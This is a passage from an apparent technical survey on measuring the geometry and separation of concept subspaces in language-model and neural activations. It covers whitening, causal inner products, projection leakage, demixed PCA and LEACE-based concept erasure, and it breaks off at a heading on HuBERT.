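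Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that canonical correlations between two given sets of activations stay the same under any invertible linear map, but SVCCA loses this invariance because it first discards low-variance directions. For concept subspaces, this step can also remove the concept. A cut-off at 99% of the variance would keep only the first axis of $\Sigma = \text{diag}(100, 1)$. The two orthogonal directions would then give the same readout, and their correlation would rise from 0.98 to 1.

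### Which covariance matrix

A factorial prompt set has more than one covariance matrix. The total covariance $\Sigma_T$ uses each activation's deviation from the grand mean, so it includes the shifts that the concepts cause. The within-condition covariance $\Sigma_W$ uses each activation's deviation from the mean of its own combination of concept levels. It includes only the variation that remains when both concepts are fixed, such as differences in wording and topic.

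The tense and number table from the first section shows the difference. The effect vectors were (2, 0, 0) for "past" and (1, 1, 0) for "plural", at 45 degrees to each other. Suppose that each combination now has many prompts, and that their wording adds independent noise with variance 1 to each entry. The within-condition covariance is then the identity matrix, and the readouts along the two effect vectors correlate at 0.71, the same as the cosine. In the first two entries, the total covariance is

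$$\Sigma_T = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the correlation between the same readouts is 0.90. The increase comes from the prompt set's deliberate changes in tense and number. Each of these changes shifts both readouts because the effect vectors aren't orthogonal. Adding more extreme levels of either concept would increase the correlation further, without any change in the model.

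If the two subspaces are orthogonal and the prompt set is balanced, the main effects add nothing to the covariance between the scores. A tense shift does not change the number scores, and a number shift does not change the tense scores. Any remaining correlation comes from the interaction between tense and number or from variation within conditions.

The total covariance is the right choice for predicting whether two readouts will vary together over a particular set of prompts. For a claim about the model, the within-condition covariance is better, since it depends less on which levels the researcher chose and how often each occurs. However, it requires several prompts per combination of levels, because the residuals from $n$ prompts covering $c$ combinations span at most $n - c$ dimensions, rather than $n - 1$. For example, a set with one prompt for each of the 84 pairs of weekday and month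 has no within-condition variation.

### Whitening

Whitening builds the covariance into the activations, so that ordinary dot products can be used afterwards. It replaces each activation $x$ with

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

which has the same variance in every direction and no correlations between entries. LEACE also relies on whitening.

Whitening maps an effect vector $a$ to $\Sigma^{-1/2}a$, but readout weights $w$ have to become $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ to produce the same output as before. After whitening, the inner product is therefore $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$ for two effect vectors and $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$ for two sets of weights. The least-squares weights $\Sigma^{-1}a$ become $\Sigma^{-1/2}a$, so whitening aligns the encoding and decoding directions. The cosine between two whitened effect vectors is thus the correlation between the outputs of their least-squares decoders.

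Canonical correlations between concept subspaces use the projected scores $U_A^\top x$, so they treat encoding directions as if they were readout weights. This is a valid way to describe the projected scores, but it loses an invariance that people often attribute to the method. Yao and colleagues classify canonical correlations as unchanged by any invertible linear map plus a shift, whereas principal angles are unchanged only by shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. The invariance of canonical correlations applies to two fixed sets of scores. If a researcher transforms the activations, re-estimates the effect vectors and projects onto them again, the scores change and so can the correlations. The quantity $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$ stays the same because the changes in the effect vectors and in the covariance cancel.

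For the toy example, the two inner products and the two covariance matrices give these cosines between tense and number:

| | Within-condition covariance | Total covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Effect vectors used as readout weights ($a^\top \Sigma b$) | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Whitened effect vectors ($a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$) | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The 0.29 from whitening with the total covariance is a concern because it depends on the noise variance. If that variance falls from 1 to 0.1, the 0.29 drops to 0.05, while the within-condition value stays at 0.71. With little noise, each least-squares decoder reproduces its concept's labels almost perfectly. The labels are uncorrelated because the researcher balanced the prompt set, so the decoders' outputs are nearly uncorrelated too. Whitening with the total covariance can therefore make any two well-separated effects look orthogonal, a problem that whitening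 with $\Sigma_W$ avoids.

Whitening is harder to estimate than canonical correlations between small subspaces. The correlations need only the covariances of a few scores, but whitening needs the inverse of the full sample covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance, but this proportionally changes the smallest variances most, and the inverse depends most on those. With $\Sigma = \text{diag}(100, 1)$, the effect vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have an absolute cosine of 0.98 after whitening. Adding 10 to both variances reduces it to 0.82.

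### An inner product from the vocabulary

None of this explains why one inner product should be better than another. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model. The model turns a context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, and each token $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability of $y$ as the next token is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$. If we multiply every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $M^{-\top}$, all the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors generally change. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it stays the same too, and the reason for choosing one inner product over another has to come from something other than training.

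The Euclidean angles of a trained model may still be meaningful, because the initial weights, the optimiser and the normalisation steps can all favour particular coordinates. But a claim based on these angles needs evidence beyond the model's outputs. Yao and colleagues add that the problem depends on where one reads the activation. Inside an attention head, a change of basis in the queries and a compensating change in the keys leave ordinary attention scores the same, so angles between query directions are partly arbitrary. That change has no effect on the residual stream. They recommend checking that an angle recurs across random seeds before attributing it to more than one trained network.

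Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product based on how concepts relate in meaning. Their causal inner product makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary them freely, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, since a word can't undergo both changes at once.

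To find one, they assume that the value of one concept in a randomly chosen vocabulary word is uninformative about a separable concept. Knowing that a word is French, for example, hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. In the mathematics, this means that the two readouts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. Let the columns of $G$ be the directions of $d$ mutually separable concepts that together span the space, and let $K$ be the matrix of the inner product. Orthogonality then requires $G^\top K G = I$. Combined with uncorrelated readouts, this gives

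$$G^\top \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} G = D$$

for some diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries. The $d$ entries of $D$ remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, for want of a principle that would pick other values, and obtain

$$\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} b$$

This is the inner product of whitened effect vectors, with the covariance taken over the vocabulary tokens instead of over prompts. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so the covariance matrix is invertible. The derivation also needs 4,096 concepts that are all separable from one another, and nobody has exhibited such a set.

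They tested the result on 27 concepts in Llama 2, estimating each direction as the average difference across 4 to 63 word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepted". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense, with the ten verb concepts forming one block of related directions and the language pairs another.

The dot product did surprisingly well on the same model, also making most separable concepts orthogonal. But the direction from frequent to infrequent words had a high cosine with many separable concepts, and English-to-French had a low cosine with French-to-German although both involve French. The causal inner product corrected both problems. In Gemma 2B, the dot product didn't capture the semantic pattern, while the causal inner product still did. Park and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma uses the same vectors for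 its input and output tokens, which may make the origin of the vector space meaningful.

At this last step, orthogonality also directly affects behaviour. Adding the vector $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}a$ to $\lambda(x)$ shifts the log-odds of a word pair that differs along $b$ by an amount proportional to $\langle a, b \rangle$, so there is no shift when the inner product is zero. In 15 contexts that call for the word "king", adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" roughly the same. This holds because only the softmax (the function that turns the dot products into probabilities) comes afterwards. The guarantee does not extend to concept subspaces from middle layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, still builds on the same construction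 at the output layer.

### Do random concepts give the same geometry?

The whitened space became controversial when Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to hierarchies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They gave each category a vector with a length as well as a direction. Making the output more animal-like shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird, and from this they derived that the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They reported that more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, fitted this prediction in Gemma and Llama 3. They also found that the vectors for sibling categories form the corners of a polytope.

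Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, called these results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the published code on emotions instead of animals, and on five made-up categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The plots showed much the same orthogonality and polytopes each time.

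The polytope objection is convincing. In 2,048 dimensions, a random point almost never lies in the convex hull of a few others, so nearly any set of categories will form the vertices of a polytope. Their argument about orthogonality combines two explanations, and only one of them works.

The near-orthogonality of random vectors in a high-dimensional space doesn't explain the hierarchy result. Let $p$ be the vector for the parent category and $c$ the vector for the child. If $p$ is orthogonal to $c - p$, as predicted, then $p^\top c = \|p\|^2$, so the child's vector is the parent's plus an orthogonal component. For unrelated vectors, $p^\top c$ is near zero, so $p^\top(c - p)$ is near $-\|p\|^2$. If the vectors have equal lengths, the cosine between $p$ and $c - p$ is then about −0.71, so they are far from orthogonal.

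Whitening and the nesting of the categories together explain the orthogonality. Suppose whitening has made all token vectors orthogonal with length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its tokens. For the arbitrary parent category "spoon, Tuesday, green, walk" and the child category "spoon, Tuesday", the parent's average $p$ has squared length 1/4. Its inner product with the child's average $c$ is also 1/4, so $p$ is exactly orthogonal to $c - p$. The same holds for any words, as long as the child's tokens are also among the parent's. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors orthogonal, but the relation can still hold approximately.

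In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new baselines from a revised version of the paper. When the team paired each child with a random parent, the orthogonality disappeared. This rules out high dimension as the sole cause, but not nesting, because random pairing breaks the nesting too. The team then shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which makes every category random but keeps the nesting. The orthogonality remained, as the critics' argument implies.

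In the decisive test, the team removed the nesting by splitting the tokens so that the parent and child estimates shared no data. The real categories were still orthogonal in the relevant sense, but the shuffled ones no longer were. In the spoon example, if the parent's average comes from four tokens and the child's from two others, the cosine between $p$ and $c - p$ falls from 0 to −0.58. For real mammals, the cosine stays near 0 only if mammals outside the parent's sample share the component that other animals have in common.

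Park also disputed the emotions example. The critics had plotted joy words in a plane defined by sadness and by emotions in general, without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, neither of which is close to zero. Words for joy and sadness have a good deal in common, which may explain why the cosine between these opposites is positive.

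The critics were right that the original plots would have looked similar for meaningless categories, and right about the role of whitening and nesting. But the split-data test contradicts their broader claim that the orthogonality is trivial. The test supports a fairly modest conclusion, that words in a category share a component that generalizes to words outside the sample. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces hierarchical structure to how often words appear near one another, and finds it in word2vec, a much simpler word-embedding method, as well as in language models. It concludes that the hierarchical geometry is robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

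None of the new baselines tests the 2023 claim that freely variable concepts, such as gender and language, are orthogonal. High dimension remains a serious alternative explanation for that result. Unrelated directions in a whitened space of 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016, so we would expect a heatmap full of near-zero values even if the model had no particular tendency to separate the concepts. A fair comparison would use random directions with the same covariance as the real ones.

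The non-zero values are better evidence that the inner product captures something about meaning. If the four languages had orthogonal vectors of equal length, English-to-French would have an absolute cosine of 0.5 with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, and 0 with German-to-Spanish. Park, Choe and Veitch report this pattern under the inner product, with high values for the pairs that share French and a value near zero for the pair that doesn't. The pattern did not appear under the dot product in the same model.

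## Projection leakage from one concept's effects into another's subspace

Projection leakage is the share of one concept's effect energy (the summed squared length of its effect vectors) that falls inside another concept's subspace. If weekday leaks into tense at 0.2, a fifth of the energy of the weekday effects lies inside the tense subspace. Principal angles don't depend on how far activations move when a concept changes. Canonical correlations use the covariance of the activations as a whole, while projection leakage weights directions by the effects of a single concept.

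### Weighting the cosines by effect size

Let $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_L$ be B's effect vectors in a balanced prompt set. The leakage of B into A is

$$\text{leak}(B \to A) = \frac{\sum_j \|P_A\,\beta_j\|^2}{\sum_j \|\beta_j\|^2}$$

The principal components of the effect vectors connect this to angles. They are perpendicular unit directions $v_k$ inside B's subspace, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the effect vectors along $v_k$. Projecting $v_k$ onto A shrinks it to length $\cos\varphi_k$, where $\varphi_k$ is the angle between $v_k$ and A. The effects along different components are uncorrelated, so the cross terms cancel and

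$$\text{leak}(B \to A) = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k \cos^2\varphi_k}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Leakage is therefore a mean of squared cosines, weighted toward B's strongest effects. If all the $\lambda_k$ are equal, it reduces to $\text{tr}(P_A P_B)/\dim B$, the unweighted share of B inside A. The $\varphi_k$ are generally not the principal angles, because B's strongest effects needn't point along the principal vectors. No direction in B makes a smaller angle with A than the first principal angle, $\theta_1$, so leakage can't exceed $\cos^2\theta_1$.

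In the worked pair, suppose B's effects have variance 1 along the tilted axis, which has a squared cosine of 0.25 with A, and variance 9 along $e_4$, which is perpendicular to A. The leakage of B into A is $(1 \cdot 0.25 + 9 \cdot 0)/10 = 0.025$. With the variances swapped, it is $9 \cdot 0.25/10 = 0.225$. The overlap score is 0.125 in both cases.

Leakage from A into B depends on A's variances, so it can differ considerably from leakage from B into A. If A's effects have equal variance along $e_1$ and $e_2$, the leakage is 0.125, and if they all lie along $e_1$, it is 0.25. When both concepts have only two levels, each has a single direction, so leakage is the same both ways and equals the squared cosine of the angle between those directions. For tense and number in the toy table, it is 0.5.

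Equal leakage can disturb two concepts by different amounts. In that table, tense has an energy of 4 and number has 2, and half of each falls on the other's axis. The number axis therefore gets 2 from tense and 2 from number itself, while the tense axis gets 1 from number and 4 from tense. Tense accounts for half of the variation along the number axis, but number accounts for a fifth of the variation along the tense axis. A leakage figure is easier to interpret if the paper also gives the energies of both concepts.

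### When effect sizes should count

The weighted figure is the right one for predicting what will happen to a particular set of activations. If a researcher erases concept A by subtracting $P_A x$ from every activation $x$, the erasure also removes a share of B's effect energy equal to the leakage of B into A.

Weighting also makes leakage less sensitive to tiny effects. For example, the fifth axis that both concepts barely used raised the worked pair's overlap score from 0.125 to 0.42, but if B's variance along that axis is 0.01, B's leakage rises only from 0.025 to 0.026. Weighting makes the choice of rank matter less for B but not for A, because every direction in A counts fully, however small A's effect along it. Adding directions to A can never lower the leakage.

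But effect sizes depend on which levels the researcher chose. Adding a level of B that moves activations far along the tilted axis would raise the leakage, even if the model and both subspaces stayed the same. The unweighted score is better for claims about the geometry itself. It is also safer if later layers might respond strongly to small shifts, since a small share of the energy could then strongly affect the output.

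Leakage also can't reach 1 if A has fewer dimensions than B, because some of B's energy has to fall outside A. The alignment index of Elsayed and colleagues, a related measure from neuroscience, corrects for this by dividing the energy A captures by the most that any subspace with as many dimensions as A could capture.

### Leakage measured in language models

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage between words and grammatical classes in six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The study used 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. It split the average activation for each word in each class into a word effect, a class effect and an interaction. At the deepest layer, between 0.3% and 0.7% of the word-effect energy fell along the class direction, so removing that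 direction would leave more than 99% of that energy.

The class subspace is a single line, and a random line in $d$ dimensions captures $1/d$ of the energy on average, so we should expect little leakage. The measured leakage was 3.9 to 13 times this chance level, so the concepts are nearly orthogonal but more aligned than random directions would be. The ratio of leakage to chance grew with model width, which Houghton and colleagues interpret as growing non-orthogonality. Most of that growth probably comes from the chance level, which falls from 0.0013 at 768 dimensions to 0.0005 at 2,048, while the leakage stayed between 0.003 and 0.007.

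Even this small share matters somewhat for the class axis because the word effect is so much larger than the class effect. For nouns and verbs, the word effect accounts for 66% to 85% of the energy and the class effect for 4% to 8%. If those figures were 80% and 5%, and the leakage were 0.005, word differences would contribute 8% as much variation along the class axis as class does.

Houghton and colleagues don't report the leakage of class into the word subspace, because a subspace with so many dimensions captures a lot of any vector by chance. The raw figure would be misleading on its own, but they could have compared it with random subspaces of the same dimension, as they did for their other results.

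The interaction overlapped much more, with between 7% and 24% of its energy inside the combined span of the word and class effects. This was above the range for random subspaces in every model. All these figures come from activations in which each entry was divided by its standard deviation, because a few entries vary far more than the rest. This rescaling changes the inner product, so the figures could differ for the original activations.

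A subspace can capture a large share of an effect's energy without being specific to one concept. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same formula to the differences between a model's activations for the same maths problem in two languages. On a multilingual problem set, the share of energy captured by ten-dimensional language subspaces was lowest about halfway to two-thirds of the way through the four models, where it was 24% to 46%. But principal components of the activations, computed without any language labels, also captured a substantial share. If A's subspace contains the directions in which activations vary most, many unrelated concepts may leak into it.

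Some papers use "leakage" for residual decodability, meaning how well a classifier can still read a concept after removing the concept's own subspace. In Naowarat and colleagues' experiments on speech representations, this score is best when the subspace fills all 768 dimensions, because removing it leaves nothing to read. Projection leakage into the same subspace would be 1, its worst value. The two measures also differ in the largest Pythia model that Houghton and colleagues tested, where removing the class direction would barely affect the word effects, but a classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy.

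### Reading one concept without the other

Leakage means that an orthogonal projection onto A picks up part of B's effect. An oblique projection can avoid this. It leaves every vector in A unchanged and sends every vector in B to zero, even if A and B aren't orthogonal. With $Q_B = I - P_B$, the matrix that removes B's subspace, the oblique projection is

$$E = U_A\,(U_A^\top Q_B\, U_A)^{-1}\, U_A^\top Q_B$$

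Applying $Q_B$ removes B's effects but also shortens A's, and the other factors restore A's effects to their original length. The inverse exists only if A and B share no direction. For the worked pair, $E$ gives $x_1 - 0.577\,x_3$ and $x_2$ as the coordinates in A, whereas the orthogonal projection gives $x_1$ and $x_2$.

This is the same correction that gave an exact decoder earlier, and it amplifies noise more as the angle shrinks. If noise has the same variance in every direction, the oblique projection multiplies the noise variance of A's scores by $1/\sin^2\theta_k$ along the $k$-th principal vector:

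| Principal angle | 90° | 60° | 45° | 30° | 10° | 5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance, relative to an orthogonal projection | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | 33 | 132 |

At 10 degrees, a researcher would need 33 times as many prompts to estimate an average score with the same precision.

Orthogonal projection is sometimes a better readout than oblique projection, despite the leakage. Suppose each concept has one direction, the two directions are at an angle $\theta$, B's effects have variance $b^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The orthogonal readout of A then has an error variance of $b^2\cos^2\theta + \sigma^2$, and the oblique readout has one of $\sigma^2/\sin^2\theta$. The oblique readout is better when $b^2\sin^2\theta > \sigma^2$, meaning that the part of B's effect outside A has a larger variance than the noise. The oblique readout uses only that part to estimate how much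 of B to subtract.

In the toy table with noise of variance 1, the two methods estimate tense equally well. Reading the first entry alone gives an error variance of 2, with 1 from number and 1 from noise. Subtracting the second entry removes the number effect but doubles the noise variance, so the total is again 2. Subtracting only half of the second entry lowers the total to 1.5, with 0.25 from number and 1.25 from noise.

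### Demixed principal component analysis

Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, developed a method that finds such compromises from the data. They wanted to summarise recordings from hundreds of neurons, most of which responded to several features of a task at once. For a language model, let each column of the matrix $X$ be the activation for one prompt, after subtracting the grand mean. The method then has three steps:

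1. Split the data into $X = \sum_\phi X_\phi + X_{\text{noise}}$, with one term for each concept and each interaction. The matrix $X_\phi$ has the same size as $X$, but each column holds only the effect vector for that prompt's level of $\phi$. This is the decomposition from the factorial design.
2. For each term, compute the ordinary least-squares map from the full activations to the effect vectors, $A_\phi = X_\phi X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}$.
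3. Find the principal components of the predictions $A_\phi X$ and keep the leading $q$ directions as the columns of an encoder $F_\phi$. The decoder is $D_\phi = F_\phi^\top A_\phi$.

The decoder turns an activation into $q$ scores, and the encoder turns those scores back into a position in activation space. Together they minimise

$$\|X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X\|^2 = \|X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X_\phi\|^2 + \|F_\phi D_\phi (X - X_\phi)\|^2$$

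The first term on the right is the part of the concept's own effects that the reconstruction misses. The second is what the other concepts and the noise add to the reconstruction. For tense in the toy table, again with noise of variance 1, the encoder is (1, 0, 0) and the decoder is (0.73, −0.36, 0). The decoder takes some of the first entry and subtracts half as much of the second, which is the compromise described above. Its scale is below 1 because least squares shrinks noisy estimates towards zero.

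Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same axes for encoding and decoding and makes them all orthogonal. Demixed PCA finds the axes for each concept separately, so axes for different concepts can have any angle between them. An earlier version, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014), describes the decoder as approximately the pseudo-inverse of the encoder. If the encoding axes of all concepts are the columns of a matrix, each row of its pseudo-inverse recovers the component along one axis without leakage from the others, as an oblique projection does. Both methods fail when the strong directions of two concepts coincide.

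Like demixed PCA, linear discriminant analysis finds readouts that separate the levels of a concept, but it is fitted to reconstruct the labels rather than the mean activations. If two of three levels have similar means, linear discriminant analysis may space all three equally, while demixed PCA keeps the similar ones close together.

### The demixing index

To check how well a readout isolates one concept, Kobak and colleagues define a demixing index as the share of the readout's variance that comes from its largest source:

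$$\frac{\max_\phi \|d\,\tilde{X}_\phi\|^2}{\|d\,\tilde{X}\|^2}$$

Here $d$ is one row of a decoder, and the tilde marks data averaged over repeated trials, which removes most of the noise. In the toy table, reading tense along its own effect vector gives an index of 0.80, because grammatical number supplies a fifth of the variance. The demixed PCA decoder gives 0.94, and the oblique readout gives 1.

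The main dataset came from 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys as they compared the frequencies of two vibrations on a fingertip. The average index was 0.55 for single neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 components of ordinary PCA and 0.98 for the first 15 of demixed PCA. Ordinary PCA doesn't use the task labels, so much of demixed PCA's gain over it may come from using them. A 2011 version of demixed PCA, which used the labels but forced all axes to be orthogonal, reached 0.95, so orthogonal axes were nearly good enough on this dataset. On another dataset, the 2011 version found no components for the monkeys' decisions.

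A high index, like an accurate readout, doesn't show that two concepts have orthogonal subspaces, and a low index doesn't always mean that they overlap. Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, applied the method to recordings from two people speaking short words. The strongest component was 98.7% independent of the word in one participant and 87.3% in the other, a difference they attribute to the second participant's weaker neural signal.

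### Testing the angle between encoding axes

Because demixed PCA doesn't impose orthogonality between concepts, the angles between their encoding axes are informative. Kobak and colleagues compare them with random directions. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $N$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$, and for large $N$ it is roughly normal. They call two axes significantly non-orthogonal, at $p < 0.001$, if

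$$|f_1^\top f_2| > \frac{3.3}{\sqrt{N}}$$

They also require a significant rank correlation between the entries of the two axes, so that a few unusual neurons can't produce the result on their own. Across four datasets from monkeys and rats, 38 of 277 pairs of axes for different task variables (14%) passed both tests. Chance alone would produce fewer than one.

The significance threshold is a cosine of 0.11 (about 83 degrees) for 832 neurons and 0.05 (87 degrees) for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Axes below the threshold are no more aligned than random ones, but this doesn't show that the model keeps them separate. Overlap above the threshold can still be very small. In the 4,096-dimensional model, a cosine of 0.06 is significant but corresponds to a leakage of only 0.4%.

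By the same threshold, some of the nearly orthogonal probes in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* are more aligned than we would expect from uniformly random directions. Qwen3-235B has 4,096 dimensions, and five of the 15 pairs of probe directions exceed 0.05. These are decoding directions, but the formula for random vectors is the same.

The test is uninformative for axes of the same concept, because demixed PCA constrains them to be orthogonal. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of neural population research, describes a premotor recording in which information about one stimulus occupied two nearly orthogonal subspaces, one persistent and one transitory. The angle between such subspaces is informative only if the researchers estimated them separately.

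### Demixed PCA on language-model activations

Few studies seem to have applied demixed PCA to the internal activations of language models. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) applies it to a related kind of data, language-model embeddings (vectors that represent passages of text) of spoken narratives. People told the story of Cinderella or described a routine, and the method separated progress through the narrative, which both kinds of speech share, from the difference between the two kinds. The researchers then tested whether the shared time axis could distinguish the first half of a narrative from the second, using the narrative-type axis as a control.

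A factorial prompt set suits demixed PCA well because the method needs data for every combination of factor levels. Animal experiments often lack some combinations, for example because the animals almost never make mistakes on easy trials, but a researcher studying a language model can write the missing prompts.

Estimating the decoder is harder in a language model because it requires inverting $XX^\top$, which causes the same problems as whitening when there are too few prompts. The usual remedy is again a ridge penalty, a constant added to the diagonal, which one can tune on held-out prompts. The penalty barely affected the results of Kobak and colleagues, but they had recorded most neurons in separate sessions and therefore treated the noise as independent between neurons. They warn that the penalty may matter more in simultaneous recordings. This warning applies to language models because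 all entries of an activation come from the same prompt, so their noise is usually correlated.

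## Cross-decoding between concepts and across conditions

Overlap scores and projection leakage compare average shifts in activation. Researchers also test separation by training classifiers, because these can detect much weaker traces of a concept. Cross-decoding refers to two such tests. Cross-concept decoding tries to read concept B from the subspace of concept A, and accuracy should be at chance if the two are separate. Cross-condition decoding trains a classifier for A at some levels of B and tests it at others. For example, a classifier might learn to tell past from present tense in plural sentences and then be tested on singular ones. Accuracy should be high if the model encodes tense the same way in both.

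### Four accuracies for each subspace

Failing to read B from A's subspace means little if the subspace doesn't contain A either, since an empty subspace would pass the same test. Naowarat and colleagues therefore train linear classifiers for both concepts, once on the part of the activation inside A's subspace and once on what remains after its removal:

| | Inside A's subspace | After removing A's subspace |
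|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for A | retention | residual decodability |
| Accuracy for B | purity (high if accuracy is low) | damage to B (high if accuracy is low) |

In the ideal case, A can be decoded from the subspace, and B from what remains after the subspace is removed, as accurately as from the full activation. Decoding B from the subspace, or A from what remains, is then no more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

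Naowarat and colleagues use three disjoint sets of data: one to estimate the subspace, one to train the classifiers and one to test them. Earlier work on concept erasure often used the same data for the subspace and the classifiers. Because the subspace fits the noise in that sample as well as the concept, reusing the sample makes the erasure look more complete than it would on new text.

### LEACE and four other estimators

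The most successful of the five estimators they compare is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived it in *LEACE* from a fact about linear classifiers. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, the classifier can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess for any convex loss, including the usual losses for logistic and least-squares regression. Conversely, a linear classifier can use any difference between the means to help predict the class.

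Let the columns of $C$ be the covariances between the activations and each class label. Each column is the frequency of a class times the deviation of its mean from the overall mean, so in a balanced prompt set the columns span the concept's effect vectors. A linear map erases the concept if it sends all of these columns to zero. Many maps do, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average:

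$$x \mapsto x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Here $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of $\Sigma^{-1/2}C$. LEACE whitens the activation, finds the part that lies along the whitened effects, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result.

In the two-class example of Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ only in the first entry, and the best decoder has weights (1, 2) because the noise in the two entries is correlated. Removing the mean difference by orthogonal projection sets the first entry to zero. LEACE instead replaces it with $-2x_2$, its best linear prediction from the second entry. Both methods remove the difference between the class means, but LEACE keeps the part of the first entry's noise that can be predicted from the second.

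LEACE thus uses the decoding directions to determine how much to subtract and the encoding directions to determine where to subtract it. The other estimators use one kind of direction for both:

| Estimator | Reads the concept with | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis | decoding directions | decoding directions |
| Class means, covariance with the labels | encoding directions | encoding directions |
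| LEACE | decoding directions | encoding directions |

Algebraically, LEACE should match discriminant analysis inside the subspace and the covariance estimator after removal, and the results agree to within a few tenths of a percentage point in nearly every case. LEACE and the covariance estimator span the same subspace, so the principal angles between them are zero. They differ only in how they project an activation onto that subspace, but this changes how much of another concept a classifier can read there.

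### Gender and profession in BERT

The biographies have two genders and 28 professions. From the full activation, a classifier identifies gender with 99.1% accuracy and profession with 74.7%. Always guessing the most common class gives 53.5% and 30.0%. For the profession subspace, the accuracies in percent are:

| Estimator | Profession, inside | Profession, after removal | Gender, inside | Gender, after removal |
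|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 95.4 | 99.1 |
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 86.5 | 99.2 |
| Discriminant analysis | 76.0 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 99.2 |
| Class means | 72.2 | 29.8 | 99.2 | 85.2 |
| Covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 99.2 | 84.8 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 73.4 | 84.9 |

A classifier can read gender from all five versions of the profession subspace, but it can also read gender from 28 random directions with 95.4% accuracy. Only the subspaces from the class means and the covariance estimator exceed this baseline, while those from logistic regression, discriminant analysis and LEACE fall below it. If the baseline were the majority guess of 53.5%, all five subspaces would seem to specifically contain gender.

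The random baseline is higher than it would be if the noise were equally strong in all 768 dimensions and each gender's activations followed a normal distribution. In that case, a random 28-dimensional subspace would retain 28/768, or 3.6%, of the squared distance between the genders, and accuracy would fall from 99% to about 67%. One likely reason the actual baseline is higher is that gender shifts activations partly along high-variance directions, which contribute most to any random readout.

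A new classifier for gender still reaches 98.7% after the logistic-regression subspace is removed from BERT's activations, so Naowarat and colleagues describe gender as redundantly represented. Removing the LEACE subspace instead lowers this to 58.6%. As in the two-class example, removing a decoding direction leaves most of the mean difference intact, so a new classifier can recover gender even if BERT doesn't store it in several places.

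The results also depend on which concept supplies the subspace. Classifiers predict profession from the gender subspace with 30.0% accuracy, the same as from random directions, for every estimator except the class means (31.7%). Removing the gender subspace with LEACE lowers profession accuracy only from 74.7% to 73.5%. The gender subspace therefore looks separate from profession, although the reverse test doesn't show separation. This difference is mostly due to dimension, because one or two scores can't distinguish 28 professions. Predicting the concept with fewer levels from the subspace of the concept with more is a harder test of separation, as long as it includes a random baseline.

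Part of the remaining overlap may also come from the dataset. If most biographies of nurses describe women, the mean for nurses and the profession subspace both include some of the effect of gender, and knowing someone's profession helps to guess their gender. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this inference imputation, because once the profession is known, it needs only the association between the labels. The 73.4% gender accuracy from the LEACE readout of profession could be largely imputation, which a balanced set of biographies would rule out.

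### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

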